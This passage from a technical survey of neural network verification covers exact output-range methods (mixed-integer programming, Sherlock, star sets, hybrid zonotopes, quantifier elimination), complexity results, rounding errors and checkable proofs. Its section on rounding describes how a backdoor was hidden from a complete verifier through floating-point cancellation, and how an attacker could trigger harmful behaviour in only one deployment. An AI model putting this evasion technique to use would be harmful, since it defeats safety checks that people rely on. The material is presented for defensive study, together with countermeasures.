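The two values of t give the two cases of the ReLU. If t = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z this gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If t = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0. Together with a ≥ 0 this gives a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. A neuron that is linear over the box needs no t.

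The constants u and −l serve as the "big M". Larger constants are also correct, but they make the problem harder because the solver starts by letting t take any value between 0 and 1, and larger constants then give looser bounds. With the exact l and u, this first step is the triangle relaxation, which shows that y ≤ 1/4 for the example network. Using 100 for every constant would show only that y ≤ 49.75. The solver then branches by setting a t to 0 or 1. One split on h₁ proves that the maximum is 0, and one split on h₂ proves that the minimum is −1/2.

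Real networks need far more splits. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) tested a small classifier of handwritten digits with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 16 neurons. They used the commercial optimiser Gurobi to find how far a wrong label's score could rise above the correct one's if every pixel could change by 0.1. With the plain big-M encoding, Gurobi failed to finish 79 of 100 such problems within 30 minutes. Adding inequalities that use the limits on each input to a neuron, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues later did in their relaxation, cut the average time from 1,233 to 174 seconds.

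Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a tool called Sherlock specifically for computing ranges. It saves time by using the mixed-integer solver only when cheaper steps no longer help. To find the upper end of a range, it works as follows:

1. Pick an input and compute its output.
2. Find the region around this input in which no neuron changes state. The network is linear there, so a linear program finds the best input in the region. Repeat from the new input until the output stops rising.
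3. Ask the mixed-integer solver whether any input gives an output at least 0.001 higher. If one does, go back to step 2 with that input. If none does, stop.

Suppose Sherlock starts at x = 1/2 on the example network. The output is −1/2 throughout the region containing this point, so step 2 makes no progress. Step 3 then finds an input with a higher output, perhaps x = −1/4, and step 2 moves from there to x = −1/2, where y = 0. The next call to the solver finds nothing higher, so Sherlock reports 0.001 as the upper end. The result is an enclosure that extends past the exact range by at most 0.001 at each end, and this tolerance is adjustable.

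Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex on 100 random networks of each kind, with a 20-minute limit. The table shows part of their results.

| Hidden neurons | Inputs | Share of non-zero weights | Sherlock finished | Reluplex finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 80 | 5 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 80 | 5 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 80 | 5 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 250 | 10 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
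| 250 | 10 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 250 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Reluplex had to find each range by bisection, though only to within 0.01, and many of its failures were software errors rather than timeouts. Dutta and colleagues say that Sherlock scales consistently to dense random networks with up to 100 neurons. That seems overstated, because Sherlock finished only 40 of the densest 80-neuron networks.

Trained networks with few inputs were much easier. Sherlock computed the range of a network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons in under ten minutes. It also found that the output of a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons lies in [−2.68772, 3.00263]. The number of neurons alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to analyze.

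Sherlock can also prove robustness. For one image of a 5, Dutta and colleagues allowed changes to a block of 50 pixels in a corner. The score for "5" stayed above 9.62 and no other score exceeded 5.71, so the label could not change. However, overlapping ranges do not prove that the label can change, so Dutta and colleagues are wrong to claim that a label is possible whenever the separate ranges allow it to have the highest score.

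### The joint output set: star sets

Computing every output vector that a network can produce requires a way to represent sets. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use star sets. A star consists of a centre c, some vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a list P of linear constraints on m parameters. It represents the set

{c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : the parameters α₁, …, αₘ satisfy P}.

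A layer's weights and biases change only a star's centre and vectors. A branching ReLU cuts the star in two, adding one constraint to each part and setting the neuron's value to 0 in the part where the weighted sum is negative. Linear programs identify the neurons that don't branch and so need no cut.

In the example network, the first star is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Cutting it at the two ReLUs leaves three stars:

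| Parameter | (h₁, h₂) | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | (α, α + 1/2) | −1/2 |
| −1/2 ≤ α < 0 | (0, α + 1/2) | −α − 1/2 |
| −1 ≤ α < −1/2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Their union is the exact joint set of h₁ and h₂, and the last column gives the range of y. Since α is also the input, the stars show which inputs produce which outputs. If outputs above −1/10 were unsafe, the unsafe inputs would be exactly those with −1 ≤ x < −2/5.

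A star resembles the formulas in quantifier elimination, because a vector belongs to it if there exist parameters that satisfy the constraints. The method never eliminates this quantifier, which is a major advantage because linear programs can optimise over a star or check whether it reaches an unsafe region with the quantifier still in place. An older method from the same research group described each set by inequalities on the outputs themselves, which makes every layer's linear map slow to compute. Tran and colleagues report that star sets were on average more than 70 times faster.

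Tran and colleagues tested the exact method on 17 ACAS Xu problems with their tool NNV and found an average speed-up of 18.9 over Reluplex. However, NNV used 90 processor cores, while Reluplex does not run in parallel. On the one problem where they varied the number of cores, NNV took 790 seconds with one core and 80 with ten, while Reluplex took 653. The average also gives every problem equal weight. The total time for all 17 problems was about 15,200 seconds for Reluplex and 1,970 for NNV, a factor of 7.7.

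Most of NNV's total time comes from φ₁, the 1500 limit, which took 1,481 seconds on N₁,₁. That is about 37 core-hours if every core was busy. The Honeywell prototype covered the same box in about 7 thread-hours, which is one more reason, though a weak one, to doubt that the prototype's ranges were exact.

For yes/no answers, Tran and colleagues also tried an over-approximation that uses the triangle relaxation and keeps a single star throughout. It proved 16 of the 17 properties, most of them in about six seconds on one core. It is unclear why an even coarser method proved φ₁ on N₁,₁ in 0.07 seconds without splitting, when the baseline SuperSimple could not prove φ₁ on any network in the 2026 competition. The two tests may have scaled the outputs or the threshold differently. nnenum, which also uses star sets, tries over-approximations first and splits only where they are inconclusive, which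 helps explain how it could prove φ₁ on N₁,₁ in under a second.

For one ACAS Xu network, the exact set consisted of 421 stars. Tran and colleagues reused this set to check another property and found that 60 stars reached the unsafe region. The tool constructed the complete set of unsafe inputs in about a second. The method scales poorly to image classifiers. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, it found the largest safe disturbance for a network with 140 neurons, 0.0036, but timed out after an hour on networks with 250 or more. That disturbance was a third larger than the best over-approximate method could certify.

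### A compact form of the same set: hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes can describe all of a network's linear pieces at once, even though there may be far too many to list. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose multipliers must be −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the multipliers. For example, if p lies between −1 and 1 and q is either −1 or 1, p + 2q ranges over two separate intervals, [−3, −1] and [1, 3].

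*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that representing a network with n ReLUs as a hybrid zonotope needs 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n equations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it needs 1,200 continuous generators, 300 binary generators and 900 equations. The toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) builds a set of input-output pairs (x, y), so each output stays linked to its input, as in a star set.

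The construction assumes that every weighted sum lies between −a and a for a chosen number a. If a is too small, the set omits some inputs. With a = 1, the example network would lose every input above 1/2, because the weighted sum of h₂ exceeds 1 there. The computed range would still be correct, because y is constant over those inputs. In general, the omitted inputs could include the one that gives the maximum, which would make the computed range too narrow.

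A hybrid zonotope and the range formula are both compact because they can be written without first working out which combinations of neuron states occur. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that a hybrid zonotope with m binary generators is a union of 2ᵐ simpler sets, and that using it requires mixed-integer programming. PyRAT's developers reported that their version worked only on small networks.

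Research on hybrid zonotopes has continued. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) covers convolutional networks, and *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) covers recurrent networks that control a system. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes during training.

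In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) study the most promising case for computing ranges. A hybrid zonotope is sharp if letting its binary multipliers vary continuously gives its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the hybrid zonotope. A linear quantity has the same maximum and minimum on a set as on its convex hull, so two linear programs can find an output's exact range if the hybrid zonotope is sharp. They show how to make a hybrid zonotope sharp, using a ReLU network as an example. No method can do this fast for every network unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, because exact verification, which is NP-hard, would then be fast too.

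### What quantifier elimination adds

The exact range of one output over a box is the interval from its minimum to its maximum, so minimising and maximising the output gives the same range as quantifier elimination. This also holds inside the Honeywell procedure, where each neuron's z-range is the range of a single quantity. An optimiser could therefore replace Redlog at every step without changing the result.

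One free parameter does not change this, since an optimiser can also find the largest safe δ for a fixed ε. The case for quantifier elimination is stronger if both δ and ε stay free, because the answer is then a relation between them. Even then there are alternatives, such as multiparametric programming, which Huchette and colleagues mention. It describes how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with its parameters, and control engineers have applied it to problems that contain a neural network.

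Having several free outputs is not enough reason to use quantifier elimination, since star sets also give the joint output set. But checking whether a star set contains a given output vector requires solving a linear program. Quantifier elimination returns inequalities on the outputs alone, so checking a vector only requires substituting its values into them. This could be useful if a device had to run the check many times with little computing power.

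One could combine the two methods by using star sets to find the linear pieces, then eliminating the parameters from each star. An ACAS Xu star has only five parameters, whereas the full encoding has 605 variables to eliminate. If different parameter values always give different outputs on a piece, the output equations determine the parameters, and substitution alone removes them. The same approach would work for δ and ε, because the change in the output is linear on each piece. Combining the methods would avoid giving Redlog the network's disjunctions, but there could still be too many pieces.

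Quantifier elimination has its clearest advantage when a question mixes "for all" and "there exists". Suppose

y = ReLU(w) − v,

where w is a disturbance between −1 and 1 and v is a correction between 0 and 3/4 that a controller can choose after measuring w. We want to know how small the controller can always keep y, so we ask for which c

∀w ∃v (−c ≤ y ≤ c)

is true, with w and v restricted to their intervals. For a given w, a suitable v exists exactly when c ≥ 0 and ReLU(w) ≤ c + 3/4. The largest value of ReLU(w) is 1, so the answer is c ≥ 1/4. The range of y, [−3/4, 1], does not contain this information, because it includes the outputs of bad choices of v.

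An ordinary verification query cannot express this question, because all the variables in such a query have the same kind of quantifier. As an optimisation problem, the question requires minimising over v inside a maximisation over w, which standard mixed-integer solvers do not accept directly. Quantifier elimination can handle it in principle by removing v first and then w. But the Honeywell experiments used only formulas with one kind of quantifier, so they do not show how large a network Redlog could handle for this question.

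### Why all exact methods can be slow

The basic problem, called reachability, is to decide whether any input allowed by given linear conditions leads to an output allowed by given linear conditions. This is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues presented a proof in 2017, but Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, describe the earlier results as claims and credit the proof to a 2021 paper by two of them, Sälzer and Lange.

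The problem is in NP because a positive answer is easy to check. If one bit per neuron specifies whether it is active, the network becomes linear, and a single linear program can confirm that a suitable input exists.

It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can represent any logical formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not p" becomes 1 − p. For a clause "p or q or r", the expression

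1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. To join n clauses with "and", one adds their values and computes ReLU(sum − (n − 1)), which is 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs must not take values such as 1/2, which would make p and "not p" equally true. One can prevent this by adding the output

ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − p)

and requiring it to equal 1/2, which is possible only for p = 0 or p = 1. A fast method for reachability would therefore quickly decide whether any logical formula of this type has a solution, and no such method is known. Rounding does not help. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete for networks that compute with a fixed number of bits.

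Another measure of difficulty is the number of linear pieces. A large number makes the joint set of inputs and outputs long to describe, but it doesn't necessarily make the output range hard to find. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four ReLUs whose combined output goes from 0 to 1 and back twice as the input goes from 0 to 1. Feeding this output into an identical layer repeats the zigzag within each of the four pieces, so L layers produce 4ᴸ pieces. Six layers have 24 neurons and 4,096 pieces. The output range is [0, 1] for any number of layers, and one can prove this layer by layer without looking at the pieces.

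Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the worst case. Huchette and colleagues cite results by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that, for networks with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. Over the whole input space, with n inputs, the average grows at most roughly like the n-th power of the number of neurons. This is consistent with Sherlock's success on a network with 1,500 neurons and two inputs. For a network of the ACAS Xu shape, one general upper bound is about 10³⁸ pieces, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of neuron states. The actual number can be much smaller still, as Tran and colleagues found only 421 stars in one input region.

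A small input box helps every exact method because fewer neurons branch. The range formula then has fewer disjunctions, a mixed-integer program has fewer binary variables, Reluplex has fewer neurons to split on, and star-set methods make fewer cuts. The limits l and u are also closer together, which tightens the relaxations.

Splitting a large box into small ones helps some methods more than others. A method that lists every linear piece gains little except the ability to process the boxes in parallel, because the whole box still contains the same number of pieces, and a piece that crosses a cut appears in two boxes. Redlog can benefit much more, because its running time seems to grow faster than the number of activation cases. An optimiser or a verifier can also benefit much more if tighter bounds let it dismiss many boxes without examining their pieces.

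### Matching the method to the question

For yes/no questions, the competition results favour bound propagation with branch and bound, as in α,β-CROWN, over the original Reluplex. The table assumes a ReLU network and a box of inputs.

| Question | Output needed | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the score exceed 1500? | yes, with an input, or no | bound propagation with branch and bound, or SMT search | many splits if the true maximum is close to 1500 |
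| What are the lowest and highest scores? | two numbers | mixed-integer optimisation or Sherlock | up to two cases for every branching neuron |
| Can the label change? | the smallest difference between the winning score and each rival | mixed-integer optimisation, or a verifier if yes/no is enough | one problem for each rival label |
| Which output vectors can occur? | a union of polytopes | star sets | one star for every linear piece |
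| Which inputs break the requirement? | the complete set of such inputs | star sets | one star for every linear piece |
| How far may the inputs move for a given ε? | the largest safe δ | mixed-integer optimisation or bisection | one problem for each rival label or output limit, or repeated queries |
| How does the safe δ depend on ε? | a formula in δ and ε | quantifier elimination, possibly after finding the pieces with star sets | with Redlog alone, a limit of about eight branching neurons |
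| Can a controller always correct a disturbance? | a condition with no quantifiers | quantifier elimination | disjunctions and alternating quantifiers, untested on networks of ACAS Xu size |

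## Checking a computed range

An exact range holds for the network with its stated weights, evaluated on real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its outputs can fall slightly outside that range. The computed range can also be wrong if there is a mistake in the formula, the simplification or the solver.

### How rounding moves an output

Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The numbers it can store are 2⁻²⁴ apart between 1/2 and 1, and 2⁻²³ apart between 1 and 2. The resulting rounding error can put the output of the example network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1/2), outside its exact range of [−1/2, 0].

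Let x = 1/2 + 3·2⁻²⁴, which the format can store. The sum x + 1/2 is 1 + 3·2⁻²⁴, halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up to 1 + 4·2⁻²⁴. The output is then

y = (1/2 + 3·2⁻²⁴) − (1 + 4·2⁻²⁴) = −1/2 − 2⁻²⁴,

or about −0.50000006. A program that computed in double precision, with 53 binary digits, would return exactly −1/2 for the same input. The possible outputs therefore depend on the implementation as well as the weights.

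Quantised networks round much more coarsely, because they store numbers in only a few bits to save memory and time. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a 4-bit example with a step of 1/7. The format stores a weight of 0.8 as the integer 6, and the program decodes it as 6/7, or about 0.857. If y = 0.8h and h runs from 0 to 1, the trained network has the range [0, 0.8] and the deployed one has the range [0, 6/7]. When only the weights are quantised, the formula can use 6/7 in place of 0.8. Quantised activations are harder because every neuron then rounds its result.

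Whether rounding matters depends on how close the range comes to the required limit. For φ₁, the Honeywell prototype's bound was about 47 below the limit, and rounding errors are almost certainly far smaller than that. For the point P3, however, the exact range of the score was only 0.0000118 wide. In single precision, rounding one number just above 1 can cause an error of 0.00000006, about half a percent of that width. Most neurons in the network add up 50 products, so the accumulated error could be a noticeable fraction of the range.

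### Cases where rounding defeated a verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs on which rounding makes a network's output violate a verifier's guarantee. They trained two small convolutional classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify its label. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted input that came closest to changing the label, and randomly altered its pixels by up to 0.0000002 to see whether the label would change when the program ran.

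They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, they found an input that changed the label even though MIPVerify had certified that none existed. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These inputs were deliberately close to a boundary, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary inputs cause problems. But a comparison between a limit and the end of an exact range may be just as close, because an exact method leaves no margin for error. Over-approximation leaves some. CROWN, the bound propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones.

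That slack doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose weighted sum has a maximum of exactly 0, so its activation is always 0 in real arithmetic. This activation is one label's score, and the other label's score is always 0.0000001. CROWN certified that the second label always wins, but in all five implementations, rounding errors gave the first label the higher score for some inputs. Quantifier elimination would have given the same result as CROWN, because that result is correct in real arithmetic.

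Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding inside the verifier instead. Their network contains a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1 = 1, where ω is a huge number. But in double precision, adding 1 to a number above 2⁵³ can leave it unchanged, so a solver that computes ω + 1 − ω gets 0 and concludes that the neuron is never active.

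They used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. All of the test images were vulnerable to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, but MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were, the same figure as without the backdoor.

An exact solver would have found this backdoor, because it exists in real arithmetic. But the trick also works in reverse. Suppose part of a network computes

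1 − ReLU(1 + ω − ω), with ω = 2⁵⁴.

The exact range of this expression contains only 0. A program that adds the terms from left to right in double precision returns 1, while one that computes ω − ω first returns 0. An attacker could use this difference to trigger harmful behaviour in only one deployment, even though a verifier that uses exact real arithmetic would correctly report that the expression is always 0.

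Quantised networks can fail without an attacker. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) reports that an earlier study constructed a network that satisfies or violates a property depending on the numerical precision, and found the same effect in networks used in practice. Bit-precise verification accounts for all rounding by describing every integer operation of the deployed network to an SMT solver. It is slow because rounding turns each ReLU into a staircase with many flat steps, which makes methods based on linear programming very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues developed a bit-precise method that is up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools.

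They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP. This is consistent with the proof by Alsmann and colleagues that verification stays NP-complete when networks compute with a fixed number of bits, because the PSPACE proof lets the number of bits per value grow exponentially with the length of the problem description. The NP-complete result is the relevant one for an 8-bit network.

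### Five checks

The first check is to take the weights from the deployed program and write them as exact fractions. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. The single-precision version of 0.1, for example, is 13,421,773/134,217,728, which is slightly more than 1/10. Writing 1/10 instead would make the formula describe a slightly different network. File conversion can introduce other differences. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifiers usually read a translation of the network into ONNX, a format that does not define all its operations precisely.

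The next step is to ask the solver for an input that attains each end of the range. Evaluating the network at these inputs with exact fractions must give exactly the two ends, and the deployed program should agree up to rounding. A larger difference points to a mistake in the encoding, such as a missing step that scales the inputs. Because the range over a box has no gaps, the two inputs also prove that every value between the ends is reachable. Asking for these inputs therefore catches a range that is too wide. If a solver had returned [−1/2, 1/4] for the example network, it could not have produced an input with output 1/4.

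A range that is too narrow would pass this test, but random sampling may reveal the error. If a solver had returned [−1/2, −1/10] for the example network, each random input would have a 30% chance of giving an output outside the range, and the chance that ten inputs all gave outputs inside it would be about 3%. When a sampled output lies just outside the range, evaluating the same input with exact fractions shows whether rounding caused the discrepancy. The samples should come from the whole box and not just from recorded data. In the digit classifier with the backdoor, the top-left pixel is 0 in every test image, so the test images never trigger the backdoor, although about half of all random inputs within 0.1 of a test image would.

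Sampling can still miss a rare extreme, so the fourth check is to have a second solver prove that no input gives an output beyond either end of the range. This solver should be given the original network so that the check can also detect a neuron that the layer-by-layer procedure removed by mistake. The query is hardest when the threshold is exactly at the end of the range, and numerical tolerances can produce false violations there, as Troxell and colleagues found. Moving the threshold outwards, for example by 0.001, makes the query easier but leaves the end uncertain by that amount.

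Agreement between two solvers is weak evidence if both make the same rounding error. Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three different optimisers on their basic network, and it gave the wrong answer with all three in every setting they tried. A second solver that uses exact fractions would be a better check. SMT solvers can do this in principle, but Jia and Rinard note that the ones used for neural networks use floating-point arithmetic for speed.

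A safeguard that takes less computation is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion and repeat the query. In the experiments of Zombori and colleagues, this did not affect the classifier's accuracy, but it stopped ω and −ω from cancelling exactly. Such a change disables the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

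The last step is to widen the range by a margin for rounding in the deployed program. If a program adds n terms w₁a₁, …, wₙaₙ, in any order, the error is at most about

n · u · (|w₁a₁| + … + |wₙaₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. Errors from the previous layer are multiplied by the weights, and a ReLU never makes them larger, so one can add up the bounds layer by layer.

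In the example network, computing x + 1/2 takes one addition with a result of at most 3/2, so the error is at most 3/2 · 2⁻²⁴. The final subtraction adds at most about 1/2 · 2⁻²⁴. The margin is therefore 2 · 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000012, which is twice the error in the rounding example. For 1 + ω − ω with ω = 2⁵⁴, the same formula in double precision gives a margin of about 12. This margin covers the wrong result and is a clear sign that something is odd about the network.

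Guessing the margin instead of calculating it is unsafe. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for δ = 0.1 and then declaring it robust for 0.09999, since nothing guarantees that this difference is large enough. The calculated margin is also valid only for a particular kind of implementation. It does not cover Winograd convolution, which does not compute the sums in the formula, or 16-bit formats, which have a much larger u.

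### Proofs that another program can check

If the second solver finds no output outside the computed range, we still have to trust that its search was correct. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Marabou that also returns a proof, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

For the example network, a proof that y never exceeds 0 starts by assuming y > 0 and splits on the state of h₁.

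- If h₁ is inactive, then h₁ = 0. Since y = h₁ − h₂, this means y + h₂ = 0. But adding y > 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 gives y + h₂ > 0.
- If h₁ is active, then h₁ = x. Since h₂ is always at least x + 1/2, y is at most −1/2, which contradicts y > 0.

The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf lists a multiplier for each linear equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives an equation that contradicts the limits on the variables. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The checker only has to confirm that the split covers every case and that the arithmetic is right. Two such proofs, one for each end of the range, show that no output lies outside it. Together with the two inputs that attain the ends, they certify the exact range.

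Proofs for real networks are long, averaging about 302,000 lists of multipliers on the ACAS Xu networks. Many of these lists were for intermediate bounds that the verifier derived. Isac and colleagues traced which of these bounds the final contradictions used and deleted the rest. They then removed bounds when a contradiction had enough slack to hold without them. This reduced the average to about 53,000 lists and the checking time from 66 to 8 seconds, but verification took 11% longer. On six benchmarks, the best reductions in proof size ranged from 37% to 82%.

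Shorter proofs also save memory. Of 180 ACAS Xu queries, 57 had exceeded the 16 GB limit. With the tracing step alone, none did, and the number of properties proved rose from 82 to 107, although 29 queries timed out after five hours. The method is still far slower than ordinary verification with a tool such as α,β-CROWN. Isac and colleagues leave proofs for bound propagation to future work. Their proofs also assume real-number arithmetic, so the margin for rounding is still necessary.

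Quantifier elimination solvers such as Redlog appear to have no comparable proof format, but one seems possible. Fourier–Motzkin elimination derives each inequality by adding positive multiples of earlier ones, so a solver could record the multipliers. This would add little for the range of one output, because Marabou's proofs can already certify the result.

A certificate would be more useful for a relation between δ and ε. Checking such a relation means showing that every pair (δ, ε) it allows is safe and every pair it excludes is unsafe. The first part can be an ordinary verification query with δ and ε as extra inputs. The second requires a violating input for every excluded pair, which mixes "for all" with "there exists". A solver could certify it by giving the violating input as a formula in δ and ε. For the example network at x₀ = 0, the relation was δ ≤ ε ∨ ε ≥ 1/2, and the input x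 = −δ works. It changes the output by the smaller of δ and 1/2, and both are greater than ε for every excluded pair.
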